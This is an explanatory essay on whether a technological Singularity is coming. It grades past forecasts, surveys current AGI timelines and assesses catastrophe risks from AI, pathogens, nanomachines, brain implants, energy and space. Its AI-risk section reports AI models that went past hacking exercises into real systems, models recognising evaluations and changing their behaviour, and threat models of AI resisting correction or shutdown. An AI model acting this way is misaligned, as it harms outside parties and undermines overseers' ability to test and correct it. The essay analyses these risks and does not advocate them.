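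No industry is close to reproducing itself without human labour yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated in July 2026, tracks how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the product's whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour. The highest share for any industry has been flat and is below its peak from earlier this century.

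### Checking the argument against the economy

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed ways to detect such a transformation in advance, with growth of 20% a year as the threshold. His most basic test, whether machines can easily replace labour, is also a test for weak links. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists six tests and has adopted three of them.

| Sign of an approaching economic Singularity | United States, July 2026 |
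|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily | hard to measure reliably |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes, as it has for years |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | unclear which way automation would push it |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | yes |
| Productivity grows in ways that official figures miss | no regular data |

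Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software were moving toward the threshold, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach it.

Stanford's researchers now follow 12 indicators and see no decisive evidence of a transformation. They rate two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue trends that began long before the AI boom. The researchers compare each indicator with its level in 2010, so they can rate an old trend as strong evidence even if it hasn't sped up.

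Growth has picked up since then. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) reports that this was the highest rate since 2023 and quotes an economist who expects AI investment to slow in 2027. Even at a sustained 4.3%, the economy would take more than 16 years to double, compared with less than four at Nordhaus's threshold.

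Much of the recent growth comes from building AI rather than from using it. A new data centre counts towards output as soon as a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first official estimate. Productivity is a better guide to the growth that AI causes, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from March 2026, cites research in which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of the investment boom and found underlying productivity gains close to zero.

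The same figures may show an early sign of the competition for resources that Binder predicts. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres squeezed out home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Mortgage rates are probably the larger cause, since housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

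Workers' share of income is harder to interpret. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). But the economist Gregory Daco told the magazine that the productivity gains behind the fall largely came before the AI boom. Haver Analytics, which removes customs duties and similar taxes from the calculation, found that the further drop many people expect from AI hadn't happened by early 2026.

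These tests count against the idea that an economic Singularity has begun, but they would give little warning of one. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings around the motors. An intelligence explosion could start inside a few AI companies and hardly affect national statistics until other industries used the results.

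### Would the other five be enough?

If AI stopped improving in 2026 and the other five technologies did as well as their supporters hope, free energy would add only about 5% to output. Implants would not make a healthy user think faster, and embryo selection would take generations to raise intelligence noticeably. A city on Mars would have little effect on how fast people on Earth invent things.

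Nanotechnology is the best candidate for a Singularity without AGI. A nanofactory that copied itself within hours could multiply production much faster than Binder's robots, and life might change so quickly that the past was no longer a useful guide. That would be a Singularity in the looser sense of accelerating change. But people would still have to invent every new product at human speed, so growth could return to ordinary rates after a huge jump in production. The result would be the "glut of technical riches" that Vinge explicitly distinguished from a Singularity. Building the first nanofactory would also require predicting thousands of reactions and catching nearly every error, which people may not be able to do without much better AI.

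Two other routes could produce superhuman intelligence. Repeated embryo selection could create a feedback loop in which cleverer people improve the method, but the children born in each round would have to grow up first. Emulating scientists' brains would be much faster, but the emulations would in effect be AGI made by scanning brains instead of training models.

Without AGI or emulated minds, the other five would therefore amount to another industrial revolution, not a Singularity in Vinge's sense. AGI could start a Singularity with today's solar panels and ordinary factories. The other technologies would then follow at very different speeds. Many new treatments and a large robot industry could plausibly arrive within a decade if regulators accept faster trials and chip production keeps up. Inherited enhancement and an independent city on Mars would take longer, because greater intelligence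 can't make children grow up sooner or Earth and Mars align more often.

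## How past forecasts fared and what is expected within decades

Since the 1960s, people have predicted when superhuman machines would arrive. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. In 1993 Vinge admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. To avoid vagueness, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and about four years remain in the period he gave.

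Kurzweil predicts that AI will be able to do whatever a person can do by 2029, and that the Singularity will come in 2045. His dates have barely changed. In his first book, published in 1990, he predicted human-level machines between 2020 and 2050. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) expected machine intelligence to overtake that of all humanity around 2030 and the Singularity to come shortly before the middle of the century. Since 2029 is still ahead, the best check on his judgement is how his predictions for past years turned out.

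### Grading Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later graded his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct. By another count, 102 of 108 were correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked nine volunteers to rate the 172 predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020, another 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019, and half of their verdicts were outright "false".

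| Who graded | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

Some of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed forecast counted as half right. Many of the predictions also depend on one another. For example, a dozen statements about faster chips will mostly succeed or fail together. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* similarly criticizes his forecasts as hard to score.

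Nobody knows what score a well-informed guesser would have got. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance because the predictions were so specific. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at grading his own predictions. Other futurists have done worse. In *futurist predictions*, Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%.

A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition, translation apps and live captions all arrived more or less in time for 2019, while computer chips made of carbon nanotubes did not. The 2020 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they rated false. All five were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch.

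Kurzweil's main trend, the falling price of computing, continued. According to Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's latest book for The Spectator, a dollar bought about 12 million calculations a second in 2005 and buys 48 billion now, a 4,000-fold gain, or one doubling every 20 months. In 2001, however, Kurzweil had assumed a doubling every 12 months, and so expected $1,000 to buy the 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second of a human brain by about 2021. At the price Honigmann gives, $1,000 buys about 400 times less. Over twenty years, the eight-month error in the doubling time means 12 doublings instead of 20, a factor of 256.

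Kurzweil was further off about the economic effects of cheap computing. He expected American economic growth to exceed 3.5% a year from about 2002, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* found no obvious increase in growth in figures up to 2024.

### Dates for the other technologies

Forecasters have been at least as confident about fusion, space, nanotechnology and the human body. The table lists some of the best-known dates.

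| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, Indian physicist, 1955: controlled fusion energy within two decades | 1975 | wrong; a laser shot passed Q = 1 in 2022, but no plant makes electricity |
| Wernher von Braun, rocket engineer, 1969: people on Mars | 1982 | wrong; nobody has gone |
| O'Neill, 1974: 10,000 people in an orbital colony | 1988 | wrong; the space station usually holds seven |
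| Drexler, 1995: a molecular assembler | 2015 | wrong; researchers place a few atoms at a time |
| Francis Collins, geneticist, 2000: treatments based on the genome | from about 2015 | roughly right for a few diseases |
| Managers of the National Ignition Facility: ignition | 2012 | ten years late |
| International Energy Agency, 2010: 180 gigawatts of solar panels | 2024 | much too cautious; reached by early 2015 |
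| Musk, 2017: brain implants for people without disabilities | 2025 to 2027 | on course to be wrong; only patients have them |
| Musk, 2017: a crew on its way to Mars | 2024 | wrong; Starship has not left Earth orbit |

Some of these forecasters have a partial excuse, because their dates depended on funding or technology they did not control. In 1976 American planners gave several dates for a fusion power plant, each tied to a budget. They also identified a level of spending that they expected would never produce a plant, and Congress soon spent less than that. O'Neill assumed that the Space Shuttle would make launches cheap, but it made them expensive. Still, forecasts that depend on such conditions are weak, and the forecasters knew about the conditions when they chose their dates.

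### What factories copy and what crews build

Forecasts have been more accurate for technologies that can be mass-produced or copied than for those that need new physics, surgery or large construction. Factories can try new designs for chips and solar panels more quickly than engineers can try new reactors. Software is easier still, because a speech recogniser that works in one laboratory can be copied to phones everywhere within a year. A fusion machine is a single project, so one cracked part or budget cut delays all of it. Each test of a brain implant needs a surgeon and a willing patient. In 2019, Musk hoped Neuralink would operate on its first person by the end of 2020, but it did not do so until January 2024.

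The pattern holds, but only loosely. Famous forecasts are not a fair sample, because people remember the ones that look silly. Forecasts about what people will want can fail even when the technology is mass-produced, as the virtual-reality predictions show. Forecasters can also misjudge a smooth trend in either direction. The International Energy Agency's forecasts for solar power were about nine years too slow, while Kurzweil said in 2011 that solar was some 16 years from meeting all the world's energy needs. In 2025 it supplied 9% of electricity and a much smaller share of all energy.

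A curve can fit for decades and then fail. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, recalls a 1960 article in Science by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who calculated that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They reasoned that more people have more ideas, which let the planet support even more people, so growth keeps speeding up. The argument for an intelligence explosion is similar. Their formula put the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date. For 1990 it gave about 5 billion, close to the actual 5.3 billion. For November 2025 it gave 179 billion, but the actual population was 8.2 billion, because people had started having fewer children, which the formula did not allow for.

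AI runs on mass-produced chips and its owners can copy it at will, so it will probably keep improving steadily. But AGI is a threshold, and nobody knows exactly how much improvement it requires or whether it also requires a new idea. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are therefore less reliable than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

### What people expect now

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that by AGI Hassabis means a system with human-level ability across a broad range of thinking. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for it, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. According to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and two months later he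 said three to five. The latest date in his range moved from 2031 to 2029 in half a year.

In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means, roughly, a machine that can do the mental work expected of an ordinary person. Legg has been unusually consistent. At the end of 2011, he gave 2028 as his average estimate for human-level AI and said it had not changed from earlier years.

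Lifland and colleagues have moved their forecasts much more. Their AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Even so, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than give it up.

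Then METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they think METR observed. They deserve credit for publishing this, but a model whose forecast was so far off in August is not a strong guide to next year.

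Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting to METR. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A broader panel expects a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039. Multiplying the expert figures gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' median date, under the same assumption, was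 2047.

The same survey's forecasts may be too cautious. Experts predicted the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that experts expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks.

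Staff at AI companies expect more from AI than other people do. In surveys that Anthropic published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the employees who replied thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today.

Sam Altman has made the strongest public claims. In July he said that people were already in the Singularity, a claim that experts rejected in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). In an interview released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He expects AI to help design nanobots and space elevators and to end the common cold, but said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. His July and December statements contradict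 each other, so he is probably using the word to describe a mood more than an event.

### Definitions and interests

Much of the gap between forecasts of 2028 and 2050 exists because forecasters are predicting different things. Legg's forecast is for a machine that matches an ordinary person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a product on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. A system could meet Legg's definition years before it met the Institute's. Hassabis's Einstein test is harder in another way, since very few professionals would pass it. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to do one job, AI research, and then assume that it will quickly learn the others.

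Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues predict when all white-collar work will be automated, a milestone close to the panel's definition, but their date and the panel's are still about twenty years apart. The panel answered before METR's assessment, so its forecast may well change, but probably not by twenty years.

Some forecasters also benefit when others share their optimism. Altman's company needs investors who believe that AI will be enormously valuable, and he is also an investor in or founder of companies working on fusion and brain interfaces. Anthropic's staff gain if buyers of its shares agree with them. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, so their optimism could be a cause of their employment as much as a result of it. But employees see models before the public does, and METR,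 which doesn't sell AI, also found that progress had sped up. In the December interview, Altman called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which doesn't obviously promote his product, although such rules can also protect companies that are already ahead.

Sceptics also have reputations to defend, since a writer who has said for twenty years that the Singularity is far off loses some credibility by changing his mind.

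### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and has found little reason to revise his opinion. He republished the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away" (Quiggin, 2026), and again in November, with a new introduction, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026).

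He complains, much as Charles Jones does, that computing is improving much faster than most of life. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He argues that whether fast progress in computing speeds up the whole economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more of it people buy when its price falls.

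If the price of computing halves and the elasticity of demand is 1.2, people buy 2.3 times as much computing and spend 15% more on it. If the elasticity is 0.8, they buy 1.7 times as much and spend 13% less. After ten halvings, spending has quadrupled in the first case and fallen to a quarter in the second. With an elasticity above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy and raises overall growth, while with an elasticity below 1, it eventually becomes almost free and has almost no effect on growth. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because computing's share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1.

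The measured price elasticity of demand for computing has been close to 1 for decades. This may partly result from how statisticians count computers, as the economist J. W. Mason pointed out in a comment on *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012). Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose by 3%, while the official measure of its quantity rose by 133%. Nearly all of that increase came from counting a better computer as more than one computer. If spending stays flat and each new machine counts as two old ones, the official price halves, the official quantity doubles, and the elasticity comes out at exactly 1 regardless of what people actually want. Mason concluded that computing was on its way to becoming a free good.

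In November Quiggin applied the argument to the AI boom. He accepts that AI will grow until it dominates the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. If they don't, he thinks AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others unchanged, and its investors will lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible, citing a chart that shows spending on AI output levelling off, but says nobody can be sure.

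Twenty years on, the reviewer has proved right to doubt that cheap computing alone would speed up American growth. But he still dismisses biotechnology as having produced nothing to compare with penicillin, although COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives. The comparison of AGI with fusion is also unfair. In 1955 fusion was forecast to be twenty years away, and the predicted date kept getting later, whereas forecasts for AGI have recently moved closer, and the dates that Kurzweil and Legg chose long ago have not yet passed.

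Quiggin's elasticity argument can't show when AGI will come. It assumes that people buy computation to help with their work, and Quiggin concedes that past demand would be a poor guide if AI could do the rest of the work too. His argument is strongest against anyone who infers a Singularity from cheap computing alone, as Kurzweil largely did in 2005.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. He thought none of these likely by 2045. Kurzweil had also expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain, and in 2001 promised a complete map of it within thirty years. Both men misjudged the route, as engineers made much progress building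 from scratch, by training large networks on text with only loose inspiration from biology.

Newer doubts concern what happens after AI automates AI research. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field, which fits the evidence that AI learns best where it can check its answers quickly. Smith (2026) doubts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. These objections allow for fast progress, but they mean that a forecast date for automating AI research is a poor guide to when other fields will advance.

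### Milestones and dates

Large machines have usually arrived later than forecast, so a company's schedule for one is best read as the earliest possible date. In 2024 Musk hoped for a self-sustaining city on Mars in about twenty years, but his earlier Mars forecasts give little reason to trust that date. Several milestones have no serious dated forecast.

| Milestone | Stage | Main obstacle | Dated forecast |
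|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI:** AI that helps with AI research | in use | people still direct most of it | reached |
| AI that does all AI research | conjectured | choosing experiments; chips | 2027, Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI | conjectured | work where feedback is slow | 2028 to 2029, Hassabis; 2050, Forecasting Research Institute |
| **Interfaces:** implants that restore some grip or sight | in use | surgery | reached |
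| free speech through an implant | demonstrated | errors; long trials | none for general sale |
| human brain emulation | conjectured | unknown level of detail | brain map by 2031, Kurzweil |
| **Genetics:** editing a patient's blood cells | in use | cost | reached |
| repeated embryo selection | designed | laboratory-grown eggs | 2033 for the first birth from such eggs or sperm, Metaculus |
| rejuvenating a whole person | conjectured | keeping cells' identity; slow trials | none |
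| **Nanotechnology:** bonds made by positioning molecules | demonstrated | speed and errors | reached |
| nanofactory | conjectured | machines that copy themselves | almost any product by about 2030, Kurzweil |
| **Energy:** cheap solar power | in use | winter; grid connections | round-the-clock supply 40% cheaper by 2035, IRENA |
| magnetic fusion with Q above 1 | designed | finishing and running SPARC | after construction ends in 2027, Fusion Energy Base |
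| fusion power plant | designed | making tritium | early 2030s, Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| **Space:** full and rapid reuse of Starship | designed | heat shield | none |
| AI data centres in orbit | designed | launch cost; repairs | first launches in 2028, SpaceX |
| independent city on Mars | conjectured | reproducing modern industry | about 2044, Musk |

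## How each technology could cause a catastrophe

In 2000, Bill Joy warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, mainly because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a machine or microbe that doubled in number every day would have about a billion descendants after 30 days, so a very small accident could grow very large. Joy also thought that individuals or small groups could cause such a disaster with little more than knowledge, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

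Self-copying and easy access don't always go together. The best AI models are easy to copy but extremely expensive to make, and a brain implant can't copy itself. Energy and space technology, which Joy left out, could do harm without copying themselves.

### AI that nobody controls, or that too few people control

A trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Only a few companies can afford the billions of dollars' worth of chips needed to train a leading model, but small models are much more widely available. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October warning from Anthropic that small models may within months be able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens. Nobody could shut down all the copies from one place.

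Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue aims nobody chose, and that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training, rather than by writing the aims into its code. The result may differ from what they wanted, especially in situations the training didn't cover. This mismatch is called misalignment. A capable system with almost any long-term aim would achieve more of it with extra money and computing power, and less if someone switched it off. It could therefore resist correction without malice. If it could tell when people were testing it, it might also behave well until they could no longer stop it.

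Nobody has seen this whole sequence, but AI models have already exceeded the limits people set for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

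Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In all these incidents the models took a hacking task too far but were not trying to seize power. The incidents show that telling a model where a task ends does not reliably stop it from going further.

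In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It kept the higher rating for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". If its models did have this problem, the company thinks its other safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on tests for hidden misalignment.

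Those tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers found internal signs that the model had recognised a test and changed a real choice because of it, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

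AI that obeys its owners could be dangerous too. Joy quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wrote that if people kept control of intelligent machines, a tiny elite would run them and would no longer need anyone else's work. Kaczynski also wrote that if people gave up control, they would probably do so gradually, letting machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually they would depend on the machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide.

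Joy called Kaczynski's murders criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. In a newer version of the worry, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought warned in 2025 that a few people inside an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and that armies and government offices might then adopt those models.

Public estimates of the danger from AI are hard to compare with Anthropic's rating. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but his estimate covered the whole future of AI, while the company's rating covers existing models. Torres also cites Axios reports that many leading AI researchers and executives consider a catastrophic AI event inevitable, and says they expect it in 6 to 12 months. A major cyberattack could count as such an event, so they are not necessarily predicting human extinction.

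### Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Biology fits Joy's description best, because viruses and bacteria already copy themselves. The natural influenza virus of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people. Joy feared a deliberate "White Plague", named after a novel in which a molecular biologist takes revenge for the murder of his family.

So far, knowledge alone has not been enough to cause a biological catastrophe. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas instead. Governments have been more capable. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military plants and killed at least 66 people.

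The need for practical skill has been one of the main barriers, and AI could lower it. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. With AI at that level, the estimate fell to 0.4% if checks on DNA orders were compulsory and AI models had stronger safeguards.

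If the experts are right, the annual risk is 0.3% without AI, 1.5% with AI, and 0.4% with AI and the safeguards. Over 25 years, these add up to about 7%, 31% and 10%, so the safeguards would remove most of the risk that AI adds. Many DNA suppliers already check their orders. In 2024 the US government told the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that do, but a new administration ordered a revision of the rules in 2025.

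Mirror bacteria are a more distant danger but potentially a worse one. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, might fail to recognise such an organism. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from the environment.

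Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the 38 scientists who gave the warning thought it would take at least a decade. Some other researchers consider the warning exaggerated, partly because a mirror organism might struggle to find food it could use. Nobody could safely release one to find out, and little would be lost by being cautious. The 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it. They saw no need to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on mirror cells.

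### Runaway nanomachines

Drexler feared that self-copying assemblers could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Joy repeated this warning, usually called the "grey goo" problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast "ecophagy", Freitas's word for eating the environment, could happen.

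The simplest machine Freitas considered would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. If nothing slowed its descendants, they would consume all life on Earth in about two hours, but the heat they gave off would slow them. Freitas assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into machines would release 100 megajoules, and that living things weigh 5 trillion tonnes in total. Converting all of that matter over 20 months would release 5 × 10²³ joules, an average of nearly 10,000 terawatts. That is almost 500 times the power people use now, and it would warm the planet by about 4 °C. Machines that copied themselves faster would give off more heat per second, so satellites would detect them sooner.

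A 2018 census found only about half as much carbon in living things as Freitas had assumed, which would cut the 20 months to about ten. That would still leave time to react, but his case is weaker for machines that float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. He calculated that they could block out the Sun in two days. Only three and a half hours would pass between a 1% dimming, which instruments could detect, and complete darkness. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors could give an earlier warning and that other nanomachines could then sweep the air with nets, though these would have to be built in advance.

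He also thought that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to digest many kinds of living matter and survive outdoors. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators at all. A desktop factory could make another factory, but it would rely on purified chemicals, outside power and instructions from a computer. If one of its tiny arms fell out, the arm could do nothing by itself. Building a machine that could feed itself in the wild would be a separate, difficult project with little commercial use. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) had already proposed making factories fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled.

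The argument largely rules out an accident, but not deliberate misuse. A country with the first nanofactory could multiply its weapons within days, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Phoenix and Drexler considered this kind of arms race more dangerous than grey goo.

### Brain interfaces in the wrong hands

The danger of brain implants is that governments or companies could use them to watch and influence users. No plausible accident with them would kill millions of people. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an American campaign group, reviewed 30 companies that sell brain-reading devices to consumers and found that 29 put no meaningful limits on their own access to users' brain data. In 2023 Chile's supreme court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator who had bought its headset.

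Brain stimulation can also change what people want. Dutch doctors reported in 2004 on a man whose implant relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With the device off, he could think clearly but could hardly move. The doctors switched it off to ask which condition he preferred, and he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on. The owner of a commercial implant service might not share the doctors' good intentions, and might not wait until users could think clearly before asking them to decide.

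Users can also lose a device they depend on, as some Argus II users did. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and she felt it had become part of her. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she had to have the device removed.

Such harms would probably become a global catastrophe only if they supported a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Police who could detect disloyalty before people acted on it could stop most rebellions at the start. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He was considering many technologies, and interfaces are less urgent than some of the others. Today's implants require surgery and the user's cooperation to train the decoder, whereas phones and cameras already let governments watch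 millions of people cheaply.

### Is abundant energy dangerous?

Cheap energy by itself would remove few obstacles to mass killing. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about 17 million kilowatt-hours of energy. That much electricity would cost less than $800,000 at the average price of new solar power. Builders of nuclear weapons have struggled to get the right materials, not to pay for energy, and making a pathogen takes hardly any energy.

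The power plants themselves are fairly safe. Solar panels are useless as weapons, and a fusion plant would hold so little fuel in its plasma that the reaction would stop if something broke. Neutrons from a fusion plant could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs, but the plant would not normally need to contain uranium, so inspectors could spot the misuse fairly easily.

Abundant energy would mostly increase other dangers by letting companies run more AI systems and armies make more weapons. It would also reduce some dangers, since countries would have less reason to fight over oil and could afford to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Waste heat would build up over decades or longer, so people would have plenty of warning unless self-copying factories multiplied energy use.

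### Space as a refuge and a battlefield

Supporters of space settlement often describe it as insurance, because people on Mars could carry on if a disaster killed everyone on Earth. This would work against an asteroid and perhaps a pandemic, but probably not against hostile AI, which could reach Mars by radio. The settlement would also have to survive without supplies from Earth. Joy also objected that settlers might take humanity's problems with them and would leave most people behind.

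In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would make extinction more likely. In his view, enthusiasts overlook the most important product of the space age so far, the long-range nuclear missile, which travels through space to reach its target. Settlements would become separate societies, and perhaps eventually separate species, with different interests and no common government. They would command huge amounts of energy and could develop dangerous technologies far from any inspector. Deudney would keep science and Earth observation in space but give up colonies.

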